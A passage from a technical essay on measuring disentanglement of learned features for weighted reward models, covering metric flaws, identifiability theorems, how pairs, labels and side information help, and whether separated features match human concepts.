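DCI disentanglement doesn't detect the fault because its formula doesn't group features into slots. It counts the duplicate as seven separate features, each an exact copy of one factor.

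The MIG of 1.00 makes sense for the misalignment, where each factor is in exactly one feature, but is odd for the duplicate and the complement. Both contain every factor at least twice, so each factor's highest and second-highest mutual information with the features are equal, and the standard formula gives 0. Carbonneau and colleagues measured 0 for features that contain every factor twice. Zhang and Sugiyama may have instead taken the gap between each feature's highest and second-highest mutual information with the factors, as MIG-sup does, which would give 1.00 in all three cases.

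How much these faults matter depends on whether the features come with names. Misalignment is harmless for unnamed features, because the user can name each one after seeing what it responds to. But labelled heads already have names, which may be wrong. If a reward model's "correctness" head actually tracks length and its "length" head tracks correctness, MIG and DCI could both be perfect, and a user who raised the weight on "correctness" would still get longer answers.

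Duplication is more of a nuisance. The total weight on a factor is the sum of the weights on its copies, so if a user sets the weight on one copy to zero and overlooks the other, the reward still depends on that factor. DCI completeness does detect duplication.

Zhang and Sugiyama's own modularity scores directly measure how well a representation meets their definition. To compute them, they hold y₁ fixed, vary the other factors and measure how much slot 1 moves, then repeat this for each other slot and its factor. They rescale the result so that no movement gives 1. When movement is measured by variance, the duplicate scores 0.67, the complement 0.55 and the misalignment 0.74. When it is measured by the largest distance between two outputs, they score 0.06, 0.01 and 0.05.

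A perfect score provably guarantees modularity, but values below 1 are hard to interpret. A nonlinear mixture of all three factors scores 0.96 when the metric uses variance and 0.19 when it uses the largest distance. A feature that never changes gets a perfect 1 because no factor affects it.

### Better features with a lower score

A score can also get worse when the features improve. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives a small example with equal numbers of blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles. Feature z₁ is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 at random for the other two, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy. Feature z₂ is noise.

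Now suppose that z₂ improves and predicts shape with 70% accuracy, while z₁ stays as it was. This is better for someone setting reward weights. Before, any weight on colour was equally a weight on shape. Now the user can cancel some of the shape in z₁ with an opposite weight on z₂. The scores fall anyway:

- **MIG:** Each factor has an entropy of 1 bit. At 75% accuracy, z₁ carries 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits about each factor. At first z₂ carries nothing, so both gaps are 0.189. At 70% accuracy it carries 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits about shape, which cuts the gap for shape to 0.070 and the average to 0.129.
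- **SAP:** With accuracies in the cells, both gaps start at 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The gap for shape shrinks to 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, and the average drops to 0.15.
- **DCI:** Mahon and colleagues average disentanglement and completeness. With mutual information as the importance, the average falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

The DCI average hides two opposite changes. Disentanglement rises from 0 to 0.24 because z₂ now carries information about exactly one factor. Completeness falls from 1 to 0.52 because two features now carry information about shape; it was perfect before only because z₂ was useless. Reporting the two scores separately, as Eastwood and Williams intended, would have shown the improvement.

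Mahon and colleagues blame the way these scores match factors to features. The scores match each factor to its most informative feature, so two factors can share a feature. In the example, both are matched to z₁. In a network trained on pictures of simple 3D objects, size and colour were also matched to the same feature.

They fix this by matching all the factors at once, each to a different feature, to maximize the total mutual information. The new score, single-neuron classification, is the accuracy of predicting each factor from its matched feature alone, rescaled so that guessing gives 0. In the example, colour's score from z₁ stays at 0.5 while shape's score rises from 0 to 0.4, so the average rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

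A companion score, neuron knockout, accounts for information spread over several features. If a factor is 1 exactly when two binary features differ, neither feature alone carries any information about it, so both cells in the table are 0, yet together they determine it. Neuron knockout therefore uses two neural networks, one trained to predict the factor from all the features and the other trained without the matched feature. The score is the drop in accuracy between them. For a β-VAE trained on the 3D objects, accuracy with all features was 99.8%, and leaving out the matched feature lowered it by only 8 points on average because most of the information was also available in the other features.

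This kind of hidden information matters less for a weighted sum than for a neural network. Each of the two binary features averages ½ whatever the factor's value, so no weighted sum of them can favor one value of the factor over another on average.

Mahon and colleagues also tested predictive validity by withholding certain combinations of size and shape during training and measuring how well a classifier later recognised them from the features. Single-neuron classification correlated with that accuracy at 0.85, MIG at 0.57, DCI disentanglement at 0.46 and SAP at 0.31. The correlations are based on 18 pairings of a learning method with a dataset, and on two of the three datasets accuracy was mostly near chance. The test also measured the performance of a classifier, not of people.

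### How far the scores agree

These odd cases may matter in practice, because the scores don't always rank trained networks in the same order. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 14,000 models with six learning methods on eight image datasets. On pictures of simple flat shapes and some variants of them, all the main scores except the modularity score ranked the models in similar orders. On the other datasets the scores agreed only mildly, with the strongest agreement between BetaVAE and FactorVAE and between MIG and DCI disentanglement.

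MIG and DCI disentanglement agree surprisingly well, given that MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity. Locatello and colleagues applied each summary formula to the same table of strengths. MIG then agreed most with SAP and DCI completeness, as theory predicts, and less with DCI disentanglement. So part of the agreement between published scores comes from how evaluators fill in the table. Part also comes from the models, most of which tended towards either one feature per factor or a general mixture. In both cases, modularity and compactness go together.

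Scores that agree on average can still disagree badly about a particular model. Locatello and colleagues show two networks whose features look about equally well separated when varied one at a time. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the other has 0.33 and 0.94, so the two scores would lead to opposite choices.

The modularity score behaved differently from the other scores, and its correlation with them varied greatly with the table used. A possible reason, suggested by Carbonneau and colleagues' noise test, is that the formula divides by the feature's own strongest link, so a feature that carries almost no information can still score well. For example, a feature with 0.02 bits of information about one factor and 0.005 about each of the others has a modularity of 1 − (0.005/0.02)² = 0.94. All the networks in Locatello and colleagues' study had ten features, which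 is more than the number of factors. The modularity score is a plain average, so it counts idle features in full, while DCI gives them little weight.

Agreement among the scores also varies from study to study. In *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) ranked 45 networks trained on the 3D objects and found that MIG correlated negatively with almost every other score.

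Choosing a learning method on benchmark images is an unreliable way to find one that works on data without labels. Locatello and colleagues simulated this by picking the settings that scored best in one training run, retraining with a new random seed, and comparing the result with a random choice of settings. With the same dataset and the same score, the picked settings did at least as well as the random ones in 82% of trials. This fell to 60% on a different dataset, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when the score was different too.

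### Settings that change the result

The rotated cup features show how the depth of a decision tree can change the DCI scores. A tree with a single split can use only one of z₁ and z₂, which are equally useful, so sampling noise determines which one it uses. If the tree for distance splits on z₁ and the tree for tilt splits on z₂, each row and column of the table has one nonzero cell. DCI disentanglement and completeness are then both 1, even though the features are completely mixed. Deeper trees use both features about equally, and the scores drop towards 0.

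A random forest averages over many trees, which removes most of this luck, but tree depth still affects the score. Shallow trees mostly use the strongest feature, while deeper ones tend to add splits on weaker features, which spreads importance across more of them. The same slight mixing can therefore lower the score more when the trees are deeper.

Using lasso instead of a random forest, which changed the disentanglement scores of the teapot features, can also hide a lack of compactness. Carbonneau and colleagues tested angles stored as a sine and a cosine. DCI completeness was 0.7 with a random forest but 1.0 with lasso. The cosine is only weakly correlated with the angle, so lasso, a penalised linear predictor, probably relied on the sine alone. The problem was visible in the informativeness score, which was 0.6 with lasso and 1.0 with the forest.

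The setting that matters for MIG is the number of bins, and one of Zhang and Sugiyama's constructions shows its effect. Each feature is the square of one factor, so the features are perfectly separated, yet the published MIG is 0.88. With 20 equal bins, the factor values 0, 0.1 and 0.2 become 0, 0.01 and 0.04 and land in the same bin. Merging three of the eleven values loses (3/11) × log₂ 3 = 0.43 bits out of log₂ 11 = 3.46, which leaves 88% and matches the published score. With 10 bins MIG would be 0.79, and with 100 it would be 1.00.

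If a feature's values are split into so many bins that each holds a single item, every feature appears to determine every factor, and the mutual information gap (MIG) falls to 0. Mutual information also ignores order, so a feature that scrambles the order of a factor's values can still get a perfect score.

The number of labelled examples also matters. Locatello and colleagues got fairly stable rankings with 10,000 examples and much less stable ones with 100. Someone who pays people to label the attributes of language model responses could easily end up with closer to 100.

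Julka and colleagues propose a replacement, the exclusivity disentanglement index (EDI), that uses neither bins nor importances. It estimates mutual information with a small neural network, then calculates the exclusivity of each row or column as its largest entry minus the root mean square of the rest. Like InfoM, EDI therefore distinguishes a feature with links (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0), which gets 0.61, from one with links (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which gets 0.40.

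The scores were tested on eight artificial cases that combine high or low modularity, compactness and explicitness. Where two factors shared one feature but the features were otherwise good, EDI's modularity was 0.43, DCI disentanglement 0.57 and the modularity score 0.75. MIG was 0.82, as expected, since it ignores modularity. MIG also has a problem with compactness, which it is meant to measure. It gave 0.45 to compact features that had lost some information and 0.49 to informative features that were not compact, so a middling MIG could mean either.

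EDI still depends on a trained network with its own settings. EDI also ranked the 45 networks trained on the 3D objects exactly as the modularity score did, so in that sample the fix did not change which network came first.

### True factors that rise and fall together

Most of these tests sample the true factors independently, but the attributes people care about in a language model's answers are rarely independent. For example, a wrong answer is seldom helpful, so helpfulness and correctness tend to rise and fall together.

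Correlation between labels can lower the scores of good features, as with the type and colour of fruit. Suppose that half of all responses are helpful, half are correct, and the two labels agree for 90% of responses. Each label then carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the other. Two features that copy the labels exactly would have a MIG of only 1 − 0.531 = 0.47 and a modularity score of 1 − 0.531² = 0.72. Their DCI disentanglement would be 1, because a predictor of helpfulness that already has the right feature gains nothing from the other.

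Correlation can also make learners select bad features. If distance and tilt are correlated in the cup recordings but have equal variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. A learner that looks for independent features will therefore tend to select z₁ and z₂ over distance and tilt. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result. A VAE normally assumes that its features are independent. If the true factors are correlated, a VAE with a separate feature for each factor would generate some combinations more often than they occur in the data. Under the paper's assumptions, only a model with mixed features can fit the data perfectly.

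They then trained 2,880 models without labels on images in which one pair of factors was correlated to varying degrees. In one dataset, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. Of the 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated version, even the one with the best DCI score mixed size and angle together in two of its features. In one feature, size and angle increased together, and the other captured departures from that pattern.

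Träuble and colleagues measured how strongly two factors are linked through a shared feature, where a higher number means more mixing. For size and angle, the value was 0.38 under the strongest correlation, compared with 0.09 for a typical other pair. Without correlation, both values were 0.08.

The usual scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew, whether the researchers computed them on correlated or uncorrelated images. This is partly because the scores average over all the factors, most of which were unaffected. When the researchers kept only the two correlated factors, DCI reflected the mixing, but the other scores changed little or not at all. An evaluator who suspects that two attributes are correlated should therefore score that pair separately.

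A few labels can undo much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues located the two mixed features, fitted a linear regression from them to the true size and angle, and replaced them with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the mixing fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels only brought it to 0.15. Linear regression fails if more than two features are mixed, or if a factor has no natural order, as with colours.

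Another fix is to train on pairs of images that differ in a single factor, without labeling the factors or identifying which one differs. Models trained this way often reached a perfect DCI score despite the correlation. For a reward model, the equivalent would be pairs of responses that differ in one attribute. These are harder to make than pairs of images, since changing a number to make a correct answer wrong usually makes it less helpful too.

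## Why unlabelled data and preference labels do not fix the features

When size and angle were correlated, Träuble and colleagues needed labels or specially made pairs of images to separate them. Even if the factors are independent, a good learner is not guaranteed to find the right features without such help, because unlimited data of the available kind may not single out one set of features. This problem is called a lack of identifiability.

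Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give an example in which a computer simulates coin tosses. For each toss, it draws a normally distributed number and shows heads if the number is at least 0. The share of heads depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so nobody could work out which pair the computer uses, however many tosses they watch.

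### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learned features have the same problem. Let v = (v₁, …, v_K) be the true factors. The theorem assumes that there are at least two of them, that they are independent, and that they have a probability density, so that p(v) = p(v₁)·p(v₂)·…·p(v_K). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the set of possible values of v onto itself, for which

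1. f(v) has exactly the same distribution as v, and
2. ∂fᵢ/∂vⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point.

The second condition means that changing any one factor changes every new feature. Locatello and colleagues call such features completely entangled with the factors.

A learner sees only data x = G(v), such as images or recordings, where G is the process that turns the factors v into data. Since x also equals G(f⁻¹(f(v))), a world with true factors f(v) and process G∘f⁻¹ would produce the same data with the same probabilities. Features that separate the factors of one world mix up those of the other, and the learner cannot tell from the data which world it is in.

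The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value that has that percentile in a standard normal distribution. The factors are now independent standard normal variables.
3. Multiply them by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that has no zero entries. The joint density of independent standard normal variables depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change, so the results are again independent standard normal variables.
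4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which gives every feature back its original distribution.

Only step 3 mixes the factors, because the other steps treat each one separately. The matrix in that step has no zeros, so every new feature depends on every factor. There are infinitely many such matrices, and so infinitely many functions f.

In the cup example, distance and tilt are already standard normal, so only step 3 is needed. One suitable matrix turns a and t into the rotated features z₁ and z₂.

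The other steps matter when the factors are not normally distributed. Suppose distance and tilt are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. When distance is 0.9 and tilt is 0.5, the matching normal values are 1.28 and 0. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are both 0.91, and converting these back into percentiles gives new features of (0.82, 0.82). If only tilt rises, to 0.9, the new features become (0.97, 0.50). Both features change although only tilt did, and over the whole dataset they are still independent and evenly spread.

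A plain rotation would not have worked here, because the sum and difference of two evenly spread variables are uncorrelated but not independent. When the sum is at its maximum, the difference has to be 0. This is why unlabelled data can sometimes be enough. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the factors, except for their order, sign and scale, if they are independent, at most one of them is normally distributed, and the data are a linear mixture of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof back to the 1950s.

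Neural networks are not restricted to linear mixtures. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that without this restriction, there are always infinitely many ways to turn the data into independent features. The underlying construction was published by the mathematician Georges Darmois in 1952. With two observed variables, the first feature can be almost any smooth function of them, such as distance plus the square of tilt. The second feature is a data point's percentile among all points with the same value of the first. That percentile is evenly spread whatever the value of the first feature, so the two are independent. Independence is therefore very weak evidence that a feature is sensible.

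### Whether good features turn up anyway

The theorem shows that bad alternatives exist, but not that a learner will end up with one. Locatello and colleagues therefore also ran a large experiment, which they later extended into the study of score agreement described earlier. They tested six learning methods, all VAEs with an extra term meant to encourage separate features. They ran each method with six strengths of that term and 50 random seeds on seven image datasets, training more than 12,000 models in total.

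The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Runs with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than runs with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

The researchers found no reliable way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. They tried the quantities that every training run produces, such as the error in redrawing the images and the VAE's overall training objective, but none had a consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. Copying settings from a labelled dataset doesn't solve this, because even good settings don't help anyone tell a good seed from a bad one.

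As the extra term grew stronger, the noisy samples that a VAE draws for its features became less correlated, as the methods were trained to do. But people normally use the means of the features, and for most methods the means became more correlated.

### Comparisons of outcomes leave the features open as well

Preference labels might seem to be the missing ingredient, since they come from people and concern what people care about. For a reward that is a weighted sum, a line of algebra shows that they can't do the job. Take any invertible matrix A, replace the features φ with Aφ, and replace the weights w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Then

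(A⁻ᵀw)·(Aφ) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = w·φ.

Each situation has the same reward under both versions of the features, so each trajectory has the same total reward and the Bradley–Terry model gives each choice the same probability under both. Both versions would therefore fit even unlimited comparisons equally well. The same is true for demonstrations, corrections and any other data that depend on the features only through the reward.

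A doesn't have to be a rotation, because nothing in the preference data requires the features to be independent. All of these are the same reward, 2a − t:

| First feature | Second feature | Weights | Sum of absolute weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | t | 2, −1 | 3 |
| (a + t)/√2 | (a − t)/√2 | 0.71, 2.12 | 2.83 |
| a | a + t | 3, −1 | 4 |
| (2a − t)/√5 | (a + 2t)/√5 | 2.24, 0 | 2.24 |

The last row is the most awkward case. Its features fit the preference data perfectly, but the user learns nothing from them because the first is the reward on a different scale and the second is irrelevant.

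Penalising large weights, a common way to keep a model simple, doesn't help either. A penalty on the squares of the weights is the same for all rotations, since the squares add up to 5 in the first, second and last rows. A penalty on their absolute values, which favours using few features, is lowest for the last row and higher for distance and tilt than for the rotated pair. If the learner can choose the features as well as the weights, this second penalty favours putting the whole reward in one feature.

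Preferences rule out some features. If neither feature contained any tilt, no choice of weights could explain why people dislike tipped cups. But comparisons cannot distinguish between feature sets that can express the reward equally well.

Adding people with different tastes isn't enough by itself, because the same A works for everyone's weights at once. It helps when combined with an assumption about which factors each person cares about. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) assumes that every person's reward is linear and depends on all the legitimate factors, and that no irrelevant factor influences everybody. Suppose all raters value correctness and helpfulness, but one also likes long answers and another likes bullet points. Under further technical assumptions, the legitimate factors can then be recovered as a block, free of length and bullet points.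 Inside the block, correctness and helpfulness may still be mixed in any invertible way. This is enough to remove a bias from the reward, but not to let a user weight correctness more heavily than helpfulness.

### The reward is only partly identified too

Preferences don't completely determine the reward either. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much of the reward several kinds of data leave undetermined. If people compare whole trajectories and choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the reward can still vary in two ways after unlimited comparisons. It can take any value for moves that can never occur from a permitted starting state. It can also be changed by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is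 a function of the state and γ discounts later rewards. Over a whole trajectory, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the first state. If Φ is the same at every possible starting state, all totals shift by the same amount and no comparison changes.

We would learn less about the reward from people who never made mistakes. With Bradley–Terry noise, we can infer how much better one trajectory is from the percentage of people who prefer it. If everyone always chose the better trajectory, we could infer only the order, so we could not distinguish 2a − t from 4a − 2t.

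For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that comparisons identify only differences in reward, and only the parameters that affect those differences. If both responses answer the same prompt, the weight on a feature such as "the prompt is about medicine" cancels out, so comparisons cannot identify it. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that comparisons have to link the items, directly or through other items. If raters compare poems only with poems and computer code only with code, the scores of a poem and a program have no common zero.

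Preference labels can leave even more undetermined when the reward model is more flexible. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the model learns both the reward and how noisy people's judgement of each response is. Doubling all the rewards and all the noise then leaves every prediction unchanged, so the labels determine neither the scale of the reward nor its zero point. The paper proposes also collecting judgements of single responses against two fixed quality thresholds, which provably determines both.

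Ambiguity about the reward can change what an agent does. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, a reward learned from demonstrations in one environment can be essentially arbitrary in another, wherever actions have different consequences there. Ambiguity about the features cannot change what the agent does, because the reward is the same in every situation, familiar or not, whichever candidate features are used. For the same reason, nobody can detect mixed features by watching the agent or by measuring how well the reward model predicts people's choices. Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as harmless if all the candidates give the same result in the intended use. By that standard, mixed features are harmless for training an agent but not for a person who edits the weights.

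### Labels for a few examples

Breaking the tie requires information about the features themselves, most obviously labels, such as the measured tilt of the cup in a given frame. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four image datasets to test how many labels are necessary. In the first half of the study, the models learned without labels, and the researchers then used 100 or 1,000 labelled images to choose the best model from each group of 36.

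With only 100 labels, MIG and DCI disentanglement mostly selected models that also did well on a separate test with 10,000 labels. SAP was less reliable, perhaps because it trains classifiers, and in one dataset object type alone had 183 possible values, more than the number of labels. These results are more encouraging than the unstable rankings from 100 examples described in the previous section, but the two are compatible because a noisy score can rank two similar models in the wrong order and still rank a good model above a bad one.

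The labels could also be imperfect. Sorting values into at most five bins did little harm, as did replacing 10% of the labels with random values. Labelling only two of the factors did somewhat more harm. The researchers recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely. In the second half of the study, they used the labels in training, which worked better than using them only to choose a model.

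Collecting a hundred labels takes little effort, but it is hard to know what to label. Using labelled heads in a reward model and having users teach a robot one feature at a time both depend on people knowing this, so both leave out any feature nobody thought of.

### Pairs that differ in a few factors

Pairs of examples remove the need for a list of factors. Suppose two frames show the cup at the same distance, but the tilt is one unit higher in the second. Only one of the features a and t changes, whereas both rotated features change, with z₁ rising by 0.71 and z₂ falling by 0.71. A learner can therefore reject the rotated features given only the information that one factor changed, even if that factor is not identified.

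Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, turned this into a theorem. The factors must be independent, continuous and identically distributed, and the function that turns them into data must be smooth with a smooth inverse. The learner must know how many factors change within a pair. Finally, for each factor, there must be some chance that two pairs have that factor, and no other, unchanged in both. Under these conditions, any model that fits unlimited pairs perfectly has the true factors as its features, apart from their order and a separate transformation of each. (Taken literally, the last condition excludes pairs that differ in a single factor when there are four or more factors. In the experiments, small differences worked best.)

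Their practical method doesn't need to know how many factors changed. For each pair, it computes how much each feature differs between the two images. If a feature's difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences, the method treats that feature as unchanged and replaces its two values with an average. On five datasets, including photographs of a real robot arm, this consistently beat methods that learned from single images. The researchers could now use the error in redrawing the images to tell which runs were good, and so choose between models without labels.

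Wrong information about the pairs is worse than none. An older method's features got much worse when pairs were labelled as differing in one particular factor but also differed in others. Pairs of language model responses carry this risk because it is hard to change only one attribute.

The guarantee a pair provides also depends on how the pair was made. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) distinguishes two properties. A tilt feature is consistent if the other features have no influence on tilt, and restrictive if it influences nothing except tilt. Pairs known to share the same tilt guarantee consistency, and pairs known to differ only in tilt guarantee restrictiveness. Editing the weight on tilt requires both properties. Without consistency, another weight still controls part of the tilt, and without restrictiveness, the edit also changes something else.

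### Side information

Sometimes each recording comes with an extra variable u, such as the time, the room or the person operating the robot. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can be enough to identify the factors. The factors must be independent of each other for any given value of u, but their distributions must change with u.

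Suppose distance and tilt both have a variance of 1 in one kitchen, and in another the variance of distance is 4 while that of tilt is still 1. The rotated features are uncorrelated in the first kitchen. In the second, their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and each has a variance of 2.5, so their correlation is 0.6. A learner that requires features to be independent in both kitchens must therefore reject the rotated features.

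The theorem requires u to take at least Km + 1 values, where K is the number of factors and m is the number of parameters that change in each factor's distribution. The parameters must also change in sufficiently different ways. If the mean and variance of both distance and tilt change, at least five kitchens are needed. Changing only the means of normally distributed factors doesn't break the tie, because the correlation between z₁ and z₂ stays at 0 in every kitchen.

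In a test on artificial data with five factors and 40 values of u, the features learned with u had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true factors. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement did not recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that the theorem also covers discrete data, then withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. The theorem therefore may not apply directly to text, though a language model's internal vectors are continuous. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) also points out that these results hold for unlimited data and don't indicate how much is enough.

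Even features that fully meet these theorems' guarantees may not work in a weighted sum. Like the theorem for pairs, they typically guarantee recovery of each factor only up to a transformation of its own. In the simplest models with side information, the learner recovers only the square of each factor. Squared tilt is the same whether the cup leans left or right, and no weighted sum of a² and t² equals 2a − t. If the transformation preserves order, as cubing does, someone can plot the feature against a few measured values of the factor and undo the transformation. This is much easier than separating mixed factors, but it again requires labels.

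### Sparsity

The other way to choose between the two pairs of features is to assume something about how the factors occur. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time. Suppose that in every recording either the distance or the tilt is off its normal value of 0, but never both. Then one of a and t is 0 in each recording, while z₁ and z₂ are both nonzero, so a learner trained to keep few features active will end up with a and t. The assumption is wrong for a moving cup, whose distance and tilt vary all the time. It is more plausible for text, since most texts have nothing to do with any given topic.

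For features that combine linearly, as in an SAE's decoder, the exact condition for uniqueness depends on the spark of their directions, which is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2k, no internal vector can be written in two different ways with at most k active features. If it could, subtracting one version from the other would combine at most 2k directions into zero, so those directions would be dependent. The SAE-based reward model described earlier has at most 192 active features, so the condition requires any 384 of its 65,536 directions to be independent. This is possible for vectors with 4,096 entries, but computing a spark is NP-hard and nobody could check all the combinations.

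This condition makes the activations unique once the directions are known, but learning the directions requires further conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that data can determine the features even when their number is unknown and exceeds the number of entries in the vector. The proof requires, among other conditions, a limit on how many features any data point contains and at least as many data points as features. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* also cites a 2025 proof that an SAE with exactly k active features and no reconstruction error has a large enough spark to make its features unique apart from order and scale.

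Real SAEs have reconstruction error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether the directions they learn meet such conditions. It also argues that the usual, nearly linear encoder is too simple to find the solutions the theory describes. SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different features, as one would expect if the conditions were not met.

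### Whether real data have enough structure

The impossibility theorem covers every conceivable way of generating data, while real data come from a world with a lot of structure. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), who proved the theorem, acknowledge in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that it doesn't account for this structure and that some learners may naturally settle on the true factors. The theorem still shows that a learner can succeed only if it has a built-in preference that matches the data.

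The 12,000 models are evidence against relying on this objection, though it is right in principle. If the images had contained structure that those learners could use, the same method with the same settings should have found similar features every time. Instead, the results depended heavily on the random seed. This evidence is limited to fairly artificial images with independent factors, and meaningful features could be easier or harder to learn from real data. The most common structure in people's preferences is probably correlation, which pushes learners towards mixed features.

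Order in time is the most promising structure for robots. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that factors become identifiable, even after nonlinear mixing, if each one depends strongly enough on its own past and is sufficiently non-normal. Nearby video frames also often differ in only a few factors, which makes them a ready source of pairs. A learner that shuffles the frames and treats each as a separate image loses this information. Responses to unrelated prompts have no order in time, so reward models for language need another source of extra information.

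Only labels can show whether the structure was sufficient in a given case, but it may not take many. A separated feature has a correlation of 1 or −1 with either distance or tilt, while a rotated one has a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with both. A hundred frames with measured distances and tilts would be plenty to tell them apart.

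## When a separated feature is still not one a person recognises

Someone who sets or checks reward weights needs each feature to match a concept they have, and the set as a whole to cover everything they care about. Even perfectly separated features can fail to do either, because separation only requires each feature to capture a single true factor.

### Separated features that no weight can use

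Suppose a learner divides the distance from the laptop into five equally common bins and outputs a label for each. A positive weight on the label would reward distance if the labels ran in order from 1 for the nearest bin to 5 for the farthest, but not if they ran 4, 1, 3, 5, 2.

The shuffled feature still depends only on distance and still determines the bin exactly, so it carries the same log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits about the bin as the ordered version. But no weight on it makes reward increase with distance from the laptop. A positive weight gives the highest reward in the second-farthest bin and the next highest right beside the laptop, while a negative weight favours the second-nearest bin.

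The table compares scores for the two versions, assuming that tilt is independent and has a clean feature of its own.

| Score for distance | Labels in order | Labels shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | 1 | 1 |
| DCI completeness, deep random forest | 1 | 1 |
| Explicitness score (average AUC) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SAP, with the bin number as a continuous factor | 1 | 0 |

The explicitness score doesn't detect the fault because its classifiers pick out one bin at a time, so the order of the bins doesn't affect the score. SAP does detect it because it fits a straight line, and the correlation between these labels and the bin numbers happens to be exactly 0. The user could fix this by replacing the feature with five yes/no features, one per bin, but would then need five weights to express one preference.

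Features can also be separated and in order but still wrong for the user. Suppose a simulator places the cup with two coordinates, x and y, measured from the laptop, and a learner recovers both exactly. If x and y are the true factors, even the linear measures give the features perfect scores. The user understands both features but wants to reward the cup's distance from the laptop, √(x² + y²), which is not a weighted sum of x and y. A positive weight on x rewards moving the cup to the right, so a cup that starts on the left of the laptop would travel straight over the keyboard.

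### Conditions on the map from concept to feature

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, base their account on the difference between the factors that generate the data and the concepts a particular person thinks in. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people judge ripeness by its redness and know nothing about those processes. Concepts also vary between people. A doctor may need an explanation to use the word "intraepithelial", but the patient would not understand it.

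Their test of whether a feature matches a concept is whether the concept's name can move to the feature. Imagine that a person has a knob for each concept and a display of the learned features. The person turns one knob, sees which feature moves, and gives it that concept's name. In the simplest case, where each concept can change without affecting the others, this requires two conditions:

1. **No mixing.** While the matching concept stays fixed, the feature doesn't change, whatever happens to everything else.
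2. **Monotonicity.** As the concept increases, the feature's average value always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues call features aligned if they meet both conditions. They prove that the first condition is equivalent to an intervention-based definition of disentanglement, so alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement. The shuffled distance meets the first condition but not the second. The coordinates fail the first condition when the knobs stand for the user's concepts instead of the simulator's, because x changes as the cup circles the laptop at a constant distance.

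They suggest measuring alignment by checking each condition separately. The evaluator can use an existing score such as MIG to check for mixing and to find which feature goes with which concept. For the second condition, the evaluator changes one concept at a time and computes the rank correlation between the size of that change and the size of the feature's response. Over all ten pairs of distance bins, the correlation is 1 for the ordered labels and −0.5 for the shuffled ones. This test of monotonicity is inexact. If the bins are numbered from −2 to 2 and the feature is the cube of that number, the order is intact but the correlation is only 0.88.

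For reward weights, that imperfection may be an advantage, since monotonicity is a rather weak requirement. Suppose the user wants a reward of 2a, where a is distance in standard deviations, but the feature is a³. Moving from 0 to 0.5 and moving from 1.5 to 2 should each add 1 to the reward. A weight of 2 on the cubed feature adds 0.25 for the first move and 9.25 for the second, so the user can express that farther is better, but not by how much.

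Marconato and colleagues also allow several features to copy the same concept, because a person can trace each copy back to it. This is reasonable for reading an explanation, but someone editing weights has to find every copy, as with the duplicated features discussed earlier.

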